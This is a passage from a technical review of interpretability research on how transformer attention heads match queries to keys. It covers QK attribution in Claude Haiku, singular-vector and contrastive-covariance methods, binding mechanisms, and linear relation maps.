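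### Head loadings

A table of feature pairs explains only one head's score at one pair of positions. Researchers also need to know which heads carried the information along a given edge of the graph. This is hard to compute with transcoders. If five attention layers with 12 heads each lie between two latents, information can pass through one head or stay in the residual stream at each layer, so there are 13^5 = 371,293 possible routes.

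Kamath and colleagues shorten these routes by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can still pass through several heads in the same layer, but not through heads in successive layers. They also tried training SAEs on attention outputs and replacing attention layers with multi-token transcoders, but in both cases errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. The drawback of residual-stream SAEs is that edges pass through the model's own MLPs instead of transcoders. MLPs are nonlinear, so these edges may describe the MLPs' behaviour only near one particular prompt.

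The part of an edge that attention carries is a sum over heads, and each head's term is its head loading:

loading of head h = a_s a_t (v_t^T W_O W_V v_s) × pattern_h(p_t, p_s)

Here s is the source latent, t the target latent in the next layer, and p_s and p_t their positions. If both activations are 1, a head with an output-value match of 1.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 1.2, while a head with a match of 3 and a weight of 0.05 has a loading of 0.15. A researcher would then examine the first head's QK attribution to find out why its attention weight was 0.8.

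### Completing a name

For the prompt in which Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the frozen graph showed only that Haiku had read the earlier "Sally". In the new graph, the edges into the latents that promote "Sally" pass through a small set of heads. The attention scores of these heads combine two heuristics, one favouring any name and the other favouring the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, the researchers took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally", but only in the input to these heads' attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The researchers suspect that they had to change so many heads because later heads start to attend when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as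 many was enough.

They also traced how information about "Aunt" reached the first "Sally". Most of the edges between the two words connect an "Aunt" latent to a latent for "the last token was Aunt", and nearly all the strong ones run through the same heads. In those heads, the main match is between "first name" latents at the query and latents for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key. If a text contains several titles, the head should read the one next to "Sally", but neither kind of latent specifies which one that is.

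The longer name, "Aunt Mary Sue", has the pattern of the table above. "Mary" latents at the query match "token after Mary" latents at the key, and latents for an aunt's or uncle's name match on both sides, while the other two combinations contribute little. Such a table has a rank of at least 2, because multiplying one score per query latent by one score per key latent cannot give large values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The head is therefore making at least two independent matches. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. For example, the bias on the query side also matches name latents at the key, so these heads tend to attend to names in general.

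### Opposites and multiple choice

Haiku completes the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' with "grand". In the graph, a few heads carry edges from latents for "small" to latents for "large". Kamath and colleagues had suspected that some heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but could not explain what determines when such a head acts. The head's QK attribution includes latents for "opposite" at the query and for adjectives at the key. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" latents, Haiku began to repeat "petit" or predict near synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective latents had a similar but smaller effect. The query and key determine whether the head attends to the adjective, and its output-value matrix maps "small" to "large".

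When Haiku is asked whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the heads behind its answer "B" attend to keys with a "correct answer" latent. On the query side, contributions come from a latent that marks the moment before an answer to a multiple-choice question and from the bias. Because of the bias, these heads always lean towards correct answers, and they do so more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question. The researchers tested this mechanism by lowering the "correct answer" latents on the tokens of option B and, in further runs, also raising them on those of A or C. They report that the tests confirmed it.

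This leaves open how the model determines that 1945 is correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" latent combines a latent for 1945 as the end of the war with latents for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes hide the connections between those words, so the researchers could not trace the mechanism further.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it recalls the color of a banana and compares it with the color in the question. In both cases, latents at "banana" feed the latents that lead to the answer, but through different heads. Differences between the source latents do not explain why the answers differ.

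| Heads | Contribution of "yellow" (query) with "banana" (key) | Contribution of "red" (query) with "banana" (key) |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | positive | negative |
| Discordance heads | negative | positive |

A concordance head attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and writes a signal that the statement is plausible. A discordance head attends when they don't fit, and writes a signal that something is wrong. Starting from the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues raised one "red" latent and lowered one "yellow" latent in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either type also reversed an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads. They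 suggest that several heads may each check one aspect of a statement, so that a "Yes" requires every check to pass.

The same heads respond to arithmetic. In "18+5=23", latents for numbers at intervals of 5 are active at "23". They match the latent for "5" and raise the concordance heads' score. Replacing 5 with 6 reverses the signs of these contributions. The heads apparently use a property that the right numbers share, without computing the sum first.

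The weights support the same conclusion without any SAE. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, a component present at both positions raises the score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if its eigenvalue is negative.

### Where query-key attribution stops

The expansion explains attention scores but not the attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but they have no automatic way to identify which competing positions mattered. In the example above, only a comparison with "Rose" shows that the match on "Mary" decided the outcome. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" simply by giving A's keys higher scores than B's. Studying one pair of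 positions at a time would not reveal this rule.

An attribution for one prompt does not show how a head will behave on other prompts. Luger and colleagues describe an early head in Haiku that does three unrelated jobs. One is to attend from the second token of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776. The QK attributions show the expected match between a latent for "1" and a latent for the last three digits. But when the researchers tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit.

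### Earlier work on GPT-2 Small

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had already used the same expansion. They split the residual stream differently, as the sum of what earlier layers had written to it. They used separate SAEs for the word embeddings and each attention layer's output, and a transcoder for each MLP. They kept the positional embedding as a separate term, which is possible because GPT-2 adds it to the residual stream. They first traced an output back with the attention patterns fixed, then chose the important attention weights and attributed their scores to latents, repeating this step as needed.

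One head attends to square brackets whatever the current word is, mainly because of its query bias. Another, an induction head (one that continues repeated sequences), helps GPT-2 write "M" after the second "Web" in a text that has already mentioned "WebM". A latent for "Web" at the query matches a latent for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier "M", much like the match on "Mary" in Haiku.

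Ge and colleagues also compared "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version that starts "When Mary and John". The answer is "Mary" in both, and GPT-2 uses the same heads but completely different latents. In the first version, "Mary" has a latent for a person mentioned after "and", and the heads that copy the name use it as their key. In the second, "Mary" comes before "and", and the heads instead use a latent for the main person or object in a text. Ge and colleagues describe this account as non-rigorous, and it rests on two sentences. If it is right, the heads choose the name by its position in the opening phrase, without a latent for the person who receives the bag.

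### Keeping only the pairs that matter

Sorting the terms for one prompt doesn't show which pairs matter across all text. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, tried to find these pairs by training on the attention pattern. They point out that much of the variation in scores has no effect, since the softmax turns every low score into a weight near zero. An SAE that has to reconstruct the queries and keys in full would use latents to represent this variation.

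They trained two transcoders for each of three layers of GPT-2 Small, one that produces the queries of all 12 heads and one that produces the keys. They trained each pair mainly to reproduce the model's attention pattern. Each transcoder had 2,400 latents, with 14 to 20 active at a time. Each pair gives a table of 2,400 × 2,400 × 12, or about 69 million, weights, one for each combination of query latent, key latent and head. They then trained a mask that removes as many entries as possible while keeping the pattern close to the original. Between 25,000 and 51,000 entries remained, which is less than 0.1%.

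That figure makes the scores look sparser than they are, because 80% to 95% of the latents were dead. If 120 to 480 latents in each transcoder still activate, the table has only about 170,000 to 2.8 million usable entries, and the mask kept roughly 1% to 30% of them. The reconstructed patterns recovered almost all of the model's performance, but even replacing the patterns with zeros did fairly little harm.

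Some of the pairs make sense. In two heads of the eleventh layer, the most active pair had a key latent for names, which fits the known role of these heads in prompts about Mary and John. Several query latents matched this key latent, including one active on titles that come before a name. Another query latent was active on much of the text and matched a key latent for the marker at the beginning of the text. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this pair switches a head off by sending its attention to a position with nothing useful to copy. Many other pairs were hard to interpret. They warn that the usual way of interpreting a latent, by looking at the texts that activate it most, can easily mislead, and probably more so for pairs.

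### Rules with rivals in them

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turn pairs of latents into rules about text. They trained an SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 Small and asked which pairs of query and key latents activate each output latent. A typical rule, "[If] … [then]", means that the output latent activates at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. They ranked up to 10,000 candidate pairs for each output latent, and about 100 rules were enough to describe most output latents well. Latents in later layers needed more rules, and the rules described them less accurately.

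The test was easy because the rules only had to separate the 100 texts that activate a latent most strongly from 100 texts that don't activate it at all, with weaker activations left out. Precision (the share of predicted activations that are correct) counted as 1 for any latent whose rules never predicted activity.

Friedman and colleagues go further than the other pairwise methods by including competition between keys in some of their rules. One output latent responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" appears earlier in the text, it draws the head's attention away, and the latent becomes less active. Texts that activate the latent strongly would not reveal this. For first-layer latents, the researchers added up to four copies of the distracting word to the beginning of texts that fitted a rule. The more copies they added, the lower the activation. Their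 figures for the share of latents with such distractors range from over a fourth to a majority. They also found a few latents that depend on counts, such as one that responds more strongly the more often "games" has appeared.

Each rule uses one latent at the query and one at the key, but a score can depend on many pairs at once. A match between "if" and "then" might raise the score while a positional pair lowers it because the words are far apart. The method also assumes that the head copies the content of the latent that attracts attention. In "Aunt Mary Sue", a latent for "token after Mary" attracts the attention, but the head has to copy "Sue". Friedman and colleagues list both limitations as open problems.

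### Multi-token transcoders

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the multi-token transcoder that Kamath and colleagues later set aside. Its encoder computes latents at the source position, as in an SAE. Each latent's activation then moves to other positions through its own attention pattern, which is a weighted combination of the patterns of the model's heads, and a decoder writes the result there. These weights are fixed for each latent, whereas the head loadings of a graph edge change with the prompt.

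The researchers trained 100,000 such latents on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each latent to one head, they needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, which suggests that the model spreads a single attention behaviour over several heads. One latent attends to whatever breaks a pattern, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. But the transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original heads, so it cannot explain how those heads find the 2.

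To explain the patterns, the team tried a method called QK diagonalization, in which each query latent may match only one key latent. In the table for "Aunt Mary Sue", this means every entry off the diagonal must be zero. They had trouble reproducing the model's attention patterns with a reasonable number of active latents. Only about 1,000 latents accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and these were for induction, for instance on surnames or on syllables that start with C or K. Adding more latents did not reduce the error. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a modest number of one-to-one matches may be unable to describe how patterns form, though they could not rule out a flaw in the training. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

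### Studying a head across many texts

HeadVis, an interactive tool from Anthropic, displays what a single head does over a large collection of texts and computes QK attributions for any pair of words. Luger and colleagues used it to examine heads in Haiku, including the one that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. The texts on which this head is most active contain no such questions. In other texts it has the same general pattern, matching a latent for "about to produce this kind of content" with one for content that Haiku has marked as relevant, though the particular latents differ from case to case. The key latents are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they aren't convinced, because they have no description precise enough to test.

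Another head attends from a country to places that don't belong to it. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim they are all in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, where chance would give 20%. The head's query vector for a country had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (0.17), so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

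This head is also an example of why attention patterns are hard to read from the words alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest pair is an Ivory Coast latent at the query and a Zambia latent at the "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, so the mismatch between countries accounts for only part of the original weight. Many of the head's other texts did not clearly fit the pattern.

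Luger and colleagues argue that the difficulty may be more fundamental than the choice of tool. A transcoder latent reads one direction and writes one direction, but a head's score can depend on as many independent matches as its queries have dimensions. SAEs on attention outputs, multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention all give each latent a single output direction. They can separate the different things a head writes, but they don't simplify its scores.

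### Filters, agreement and binding

A large entry in a query-key table can reflect quite different computations. The bracket head in GPT-2 and the bias towards names in Haiku are category filters, since every member of the category receives the same score. A filter on "any name" cannot distinguish between two people in a sentence. The "name of an aunt or uncle" match may also be a category filter. In a story with an Aunt Sally and an Uncle Bob, Haiku could not use a latent that covers both to predict whose name follows the next "Aunt". It would need the more specific "last token was Aunt" latent, or something like it.

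The concordance heads test whether two properties agree. A single entry can't show this, because a head that responds to any color with any fruit would also have a positive weight for "yellow" and "banana". Ruling that out required the comparison with "red" and the intervention that swapped the two colors. The match between a country and cities outside it is the same kind of test, with the sign reversed.

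Such a test can rely entirely on stored knowledge. In "The apple is yellow and the banana is red", a concordance head that used only the latents for "yellow" and "banana" would signal agreement, although the sentence describes the apple as yellow. Kamath and colleagues did not try prompts like this, and they list binding among the applications they hope to study next.

The match between "Mary" and "token after Mary" comes closer to binding, because which word follows "Mary" depends on the text, not on general knowledge. An earlier head attaches a label to "Sue", and a later head matches on that label. QK attribution can explain both steps if applied twice, as Kamath and colleagues did for "Aunt Sally". The label in that example records which word came before, a simpler fact than who did what to whom.

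For "the dog chased the cat", a head could similarly attach a "patient" label to "cat", and a question about who ran away could then produce a query that matches "patient". That match would be a filter, since the binding would have happened earlier, when the label was attached to "cat" and not "dog". In "the cat was chased by the dog", the label cannot be at "cat" because "cat" comes before the verb. The query would have to contain something else, perhaps "first animal mentioned", computed at a later position from the passive verb. The two sentences would give the same answer through different pairs, as the two orders of "Mary" and "John" do in GPT-2, and a researcher who looked only at the final match would find no role in the passive sentence.

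Finding the earlier steps depends on whether the SAE has a latent for the label. If it doesn't, the label ends up in the error terms, and the table has no row or column for it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) avoid this dependence in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* by looking for the matching directions in the queries and keys without a dictionary.

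## Low-dimensional subspaces where queries match keys

Without a dictionary, a researcher can look for the directions that a head matches by analyzing the head's weights, or by comparing the queries and keys it produces on prompts where the right match is known in advance.

### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head's query-key matrix,

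W_QK = σ_1 u_1 w_1^T + σ_2 u_2 w_2^T + …

The u's are perpendicular directions of length one for the query position, the w's are the same for the key position, and the singular values σ are weights in decreasing order. The attention score becomes

score(q, k) = σ_1 (u_1^T x_q)(w_1^T x_k) + σ_2 (u_2^T x_q)(w_2^T x_k) + …

Each query direction pairs with exactly one key direction. In GPT-2 Small, a head's queries and keys have 64 dimensions, so the attention score has at most 64 terms, far fewer than the number of entries in a table of latent pairs.

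Every matrix has an SVD, even a random one, so the directions it returns need not mean anything. In the invented scores for "Aunt Mary Sue", a match on "Mary" adds 3 points and a match on aunts' and uncles' names adds 2. If the feature directions at each position are perpendicular, the SVD returns these two matches. If both matches added 2 points, it could equally return "Mary plus aunt" and "Mary minus aunt", because those pieces add up to the same matrix.

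Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when singular vectors match features. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, with a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was at the query and another at the key. The trained head had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along the two features. Those features had also become perpendicular to the other 18. They also proved that, for a single pair, the match is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions, while uneven overlaps tilt the singular vectors away from the features. In a larger model, the singular vectors matched all 20 pairs that the head had to detect. The target scores in that run all differed, ranging from 26 to 7, so the ambiguity in the "Mary" example could not arise.

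### Tracing signals between heads

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but if singular vectors match them, only a few of the 64 terms should matter for any one score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) found this in GPT-2 Small, using 256 prompts of the Mary and John kind and cases where a head put more than half its weight on one position. The paper treated the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise. If the terms were 9, 6, 2, 1, 0.5, −1 and −3, the last five would add up to −0.5 and be dropped, leaving 9 and 6 to explain a score of 14.5. In GPT-2 Small, at most 20 terms usually remained, and often just two or three. This rule makes the scores look slightly sparser than they are, because it also discards positive terms that negative ones happen to cancel.

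The number of terms depends on what the head does. Head 8.6 (head 6 of layer 8, counting from zero) is one of the S-inhibition heads, which turn attention away from the repeated name. It used the same six or so directions on most prompts. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one direction. A head that detects repeated words used many, presumably because checking whether two words are identical requires comparing most of their dimensions. Low-dimensional subspaces therefore suit heads that match a few features better than heads that compare whole words.

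To find where a signal came from, Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head wrote along the remaining directions. They kept the smallest group of heads that supplied 70% of the total and repeated the step from those heads. When they used all 64 directions, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to the name-mover heads, which copy the answer, but with only the remaining directions, head 8.6 stood out, as expected from the known circuit for this task. Of the heads in the trace's most frequent links, 52% belonged to the known circuit, and these made up 69% of that circuit's heads. The other heads in the trace could be errors or heads that the earlier study missed.

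Subtracting one of these signals from a head's output usually made GPT-2 favour the correct name less, and adding it had the opposite effect. These edits barely changed the vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 between before and after. The traces covered only attention heads, not MLPs.

Because of the softmax, a high score does not guarantee attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore started from a position that a head attends to and looked for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had written nothing into that subspace. They replaced the softmax with a linear substitute, which their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines as the position's score minus the average score of the other positions.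 This difference is positive whenever a position gets more than an equal share of the attention, but it can also be positive when the share is small. With scaled scores of 2, 5 and −10, the position that scores 2 is 4.5 above the average of the others, yet it gets less than 5% of the attention.

### Smaller graphs with ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, ACC++, that uses the softmax itself. ACC++ treats each earlier component's output along each singular direction as a separate candidate signal and uses Integrated Gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight. It then removes them one by one until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in a graph for that prompt, and ACC++ repeats the procedure on the earlier heads. The whole process takes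 one run of the model. For models with rotary embeddings, ACC++ rotates the residual stream vectors instead of W_QK, so each head has a single W_QK regardless of the distance between tokens.

On the prompts about Mary and John, the graphs were much smaller than those of the 2025 method:

| Model | Edges per prompt, 2025 method | Edges per prompt, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
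| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

Most ACC++ signals used only one singular direction. Language models described each signal from the texts where it was strongest and judged whether the description fitted. By the researchers' criterion, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. This criterion is lenient, since a description only has to fit the strongest texts reliably better than random ones. The graphs also stop at MLPs, because ACC++ does not trace what led an MLP to write a signal.

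The graphs for GPT-2 fell into two clusters, depending on whether the person who receives the object came first or second in the opening phrase. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to", and a name-mover head attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the recipient comes first, the same name-mover head relies on vaguer signals, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". These graphs and Ge and colleagues' comparison of the two orders with SAE latents both suggest that GPT-2 picks the name by its place in the phrase, and neither method found a signal that marks a name as the recipient.

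Pythia's graphs clustered by the sentence's wording instead. In mGPT, a multilingual model, graphs for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts clustered first by the order of the names and then by language, so the languages seem to share some signals but not others.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a head's query and key matrices into subcomponents instead of singular vectors. One query subcomponent responds strongly to verbs like "is" and "are", but it affects attention only when an earlier token activates a matching key subcomponent.

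### Contrastive covariance

With singular vectors, a researcher gets the directions first and has to work out their meaning afterwards. Lee and colleagues work in the opposite order. They choose a variable, such as the category that a prompt asks for, and calculate which directions in the queries and keys carry it. In the following, q and k stand for a head's query and key vectors. The method has four steps:

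1. For each query q, choose a key k⁺ that matches it in the chosen variable and a key k⁻ that does not, keeping all other variables the same in both keys.
2. Average the outer product qk^T over many pairs of each kind. This gives two tables, one for each kind of key.
3. Subtract the tables: ΔC = E[q k⁺^T] − E[q k⁻^T]
4. Take the SVD of ΔC. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares is the variable's rank, the number of dimensions it occupies. The corresponding singular vectors span its subspace in the queries and in the keys.

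A small example shows why the other variables must stay the same. Suppose the query is (a, b), where a and b are each +1 or −1 at random, and a is the variable of interest.

| Keys | Average of qk^T |
|---|---|
| Match in a and b: (a, b) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Differ in a only: (−a, b) | rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Differ in a and b: (−a, −b) | rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1) |

Subtracting the second table from the first leaves rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), which has rank 1 and correctly points to the first entry. Subtracting the third table from the first leaves rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has rank 2 and wrongly includes b.

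Lee and colleagues tested the method on single attention heads that they trained themselves, so that the right answer was known. Each of 16 positions carried a label and two hidden variables, vectors of length r_1 and r_2. The query carried the same two variables as one of the positions, encoded with different matrices, and the head had to return that position's label. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions and mostly reached 99% accuracy.

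The method recovered both ranks as long as r_1 + r_2 stayed below the head's dimension. Beyond that point, the head stored the variables in superposition, directions from one variable interacted with directions from the other, and the method no longer recovered the right ranks. Even without superposition, the head's units could be smaller than the ones the researchers had defined. The head matched each number in a list separately because the numbers were independent.

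To test whether a subspace matters, the researchers swapped the coordinates within it between the key at the correct position and a key at another, leaving the rest of both keys unchanged. Swapping the coordinates for both variables moved all the attention to the other position. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention, except when r_1 + r_2 was close to the size of the head, where any swap replaces nearly the whole key.

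### Categories in Llama

The method also works on language models. The main experiments used Llama 3.1-8B, with Qwen 3-4B as a second model. One set of heads in Llama attends to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Lee and colleagues built 2,000 prompts and compared keys for items in the requested category with keys for the other items. The method found a rank-1 subspace for each of fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Exchanging coordinates in the five-dimensional subspace they span moved attention between categories, such as from a fruit to an animal, far better than exchanging them in a random subspace. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads probably match other features too.

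These heads filter by category, which doesn't require binding because an apple is a fruit in every prompt. Binding involves arbitrary pairings set by the prompt, such as which object is in which lettered box.

### Three ways to find the other half of a pair

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how models answer questions about such lists. Earlier work suggested that a model tracks the relevant pair's position in the list, such as second, and returns the item from that position. Lee and colleagues call this the order mechanism. In the lexical mechanism, the model retrieves the item paired with the word in the question. In the reflexive mechanism, the model uses a pointer directly to the answer, which an earlier step has already found.

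To separate the three, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two prompts with the same names and foods.

| Prompt | 1st pair | 2nd pair | 3rd pair | 4th pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Alternative | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They then patched the residual stream vector at the last token of the alternative prompt into the run on the original. If the vector encodes "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it encodes a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the vector has no binding information at that layer, the answer would stay "tea".

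All three mechanisms appeared in varying mixtures in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, Google's Gemma 2 2B relied on order at the beginning and end of the list, but order accounted for only about 20% of its answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers there came from positions near the one the vector indicated, so the order signal is imprecise.

The mix also depended on where the answer came in its group. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain information about "Tim", so a lexical match can answer "What does Tim love?". It cannot answer "Who loves tea?", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and the vector at "Tim" therefore contains no information about it. For questions like this, the models relied on the pointer.

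To test whether the vector was a pointer or the answer itself, the researchers gave the alternative prompt an answer, "cod", that didn't occur in the original. Inserting the vector from the alternative prompt into the original did not make the model say "cod", as expected of a pointer whose target is missing. Inserting it one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, did make the model say "cod".

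Gur-Arieh and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the model's probabilities by adding a bell curve around the place indicated by order, a spike for the lexical match, and a spike for the pointer. On one task with Gemma 2 2B, its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula that put all the probability on the place indicated by order scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading the probability evenly.

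### Order and lexical subspaces

Lee and colleagues looked for the order and lexical mechanisms inside individual heads. They wrote 3,000 prompts, each with nine pairs like "the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about one of the objects. Nine heads in Llama attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. The queries came from the last token and the keys from the box labels.

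For the lexical subspace, they copied each prompt and replaced the object in question, so that "the jam is in box Z" became "the pen is in box Z". They used the key for "Z" in the original as k⁺ and the key for "Z" in the copy as k⁻. The two boxes have the same label and list position, and differ only in the object. This subspace usually had rank 9 or 10.

For order, k⁺ came from the box in the same list position as the queried object, and k⁻ from the other boxes. The question was always about the same object, whose position varied. This comparison is less clean because the box in the right position also holds the right object, so a direction for that object could end up in the order subspace. The researchers partly guarded against this by testing the subspace on prompts that asked about other objects, where such a direction should be of little use.

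The order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3. Nine places cannot all have perpendicular directions in so few dimensions, so a query for the fifth place must partly match the keys for some other places. That fits the blurred order signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, although they studied the vector at the last token rather than individual heads. When Lee and colleagues plotted the queries and keys within the order subspace, those for the same place lined up.

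They then ran the exchange test on 1,000 new prompts, using the keys of the correct box and another box chosen at random. Exchanging only the order coordinates, or only the lexical ones, moved some of the attention to the other box. Exchanging both moved most of it, while exchanging coordinates in random subspaces of the same rank had a negligible effect. So these heads use both kinds of information.

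### How much of the score the subspaces explain

A score is linear in the query, so it splits in the same way as the query does. Lee and colleagues first took the part of the query inside the order subspace, then the part of the remainder inside the lexical subspace, and left the rest as unexplained:

score = (order part) + (lexical part) + (unexplained part)

The split is exact, but it assigns any overlap between the two subspaces to whichever comes first. In the example head, the lexical part was larger than the order part, although this may be due to the lexical subspace's higher rank. The split also showed the unexplained part and exposed partial errors that the softmax could hide, such as the order part favouring one wrong box and the lexical part another.

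The unexplained part, like the bias and error terms in a table of latent pairs, shows how much is missing but doesn't identify what is missing.

### Matching by order is not matching by role

This is more direct evidence about binding than most scores for pairs of latents. The box that holds the jam changes from prompt to prompt, so a head cannot find it from stored knowledge. Exchanging a few coordinates redirects the head to another box, and the random subspaces show that an arbitrary change would not have this effect.

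However, to build the matching and non-matching pairs, a researcher must already suspect that order or the queried object matters, and write prompts that vary one while holding the other fixed. A property that nobody thought to vary would stay in the unexplained part. Researchers can find singular vectors without such a guess, but must label them afterwards, and those labels are less certain. Lee and colleagues list finding query-key subspaces without supervision as future work.

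The exchange test also provides little evidence about the binding itself. As with a match on a "patient" label, earlier layers must already have moved information about the jam to "Z", and the heads in these experiments only read the result.

Order and lexical matching can also succeed without any representation of who did what. In a list of boxes, every pair has the same relation, and a head that attends to box labels never has to select which half of the pair to return. In sentences like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the person always comes first. Neither order nor lexical matching is enough to answer "Who chased the cat?" after "The cat chased the hen, and the cat was chased by the dog". A lexical match on "cat" fits both "hen" and "dog", and the position of the pair doesn't help because the cat is in both pairs. The model has to represent that the dog was the chaser. Gur-Arieh and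 colleagues used only lists in which every item was different, so no item could have two roles.

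## Relations as linear maps from one entity to another

Every pair in the lists of boxes and foods stood in the same relation. Another line of research tries to describe the relation itself. If s is a language model's vector for "Miles Davis" and o is its vector for "trumpet", then "plays the instrument" might correspond to a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

o ≈ Ws + b

with the same W and b for every musician. Mathematicians call such a function affine, or linear if b is zero. "Was born in" would have a different W or b. Unlike a list of features, this formula takes one item and returns the other.

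### Matrices for numbers and families

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, applied this idea without the constant b. They gave each concept a vector and each relation a matrix, and trained both on triplets such as (4, +3, 7), using arithmetic modulo 10. With two entries per vector, one solution places the ten numbers around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and makes every operation a rotation. The number 4 is at 144 degrees, and the matrix for +3 rotates it by 108 degrees to 252 degrees, where 7 is. After training on 70 of the 90 possible triplets, the system found an equivalent arrangement and completed all 90 correctly.

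These matrices are directed. Applying +3 to 4 gives 7, but applying it to 7 gives 0, so the relation holds for (4, 7) but not for (7, 4). By contrast, a bilinear layer gives a pair the same weight in either order.

A linear map returns a single point even when a relation has several correct answers. In data about two families, the "aunt" matrix sent Colin's vector to a point 1.61 from one of his aunts, 1.65 from the other and 3.06 from the next closest person. With both facts about Colin's aunts withheld, the system still identified them from the other family relations. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001) used the method to represent trees and lists.

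Their system had such matrices because they built them in. A language model's training doesn't require them, so researchers have to check whether the model's computation resembles multiplying by one.

### Estimating a map from a language model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for these maps in three models with up to 13 billion parameters. They took s from a middle layer at the last token of the subject, such as "Davis". They took o from the final layer at the position where the model predicts the object. Everything the model computes in between is a nonlinear function F, but close to one subject s_0 it is approximately

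F(s) ≈ F(s_0) + J(s − s_0)

where J is the Jacobian of F at s_0. This has the form Ws + b, with W = J and b = F(s_0) − Js_0. To get a map for the relation instead of for one subject, the researchers averaged W and b over eight examples. Each example's prompt also contained the other seven as solved cases, so that the model would give the right kind of answer. This procedure involves no training, unlike the Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues.

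The averaged W had a flaw, because it understated how much the output changes from one subject to another. For four relations that the team checked, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W predicted. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β, which they set once per model:

o ≈ βWs + b

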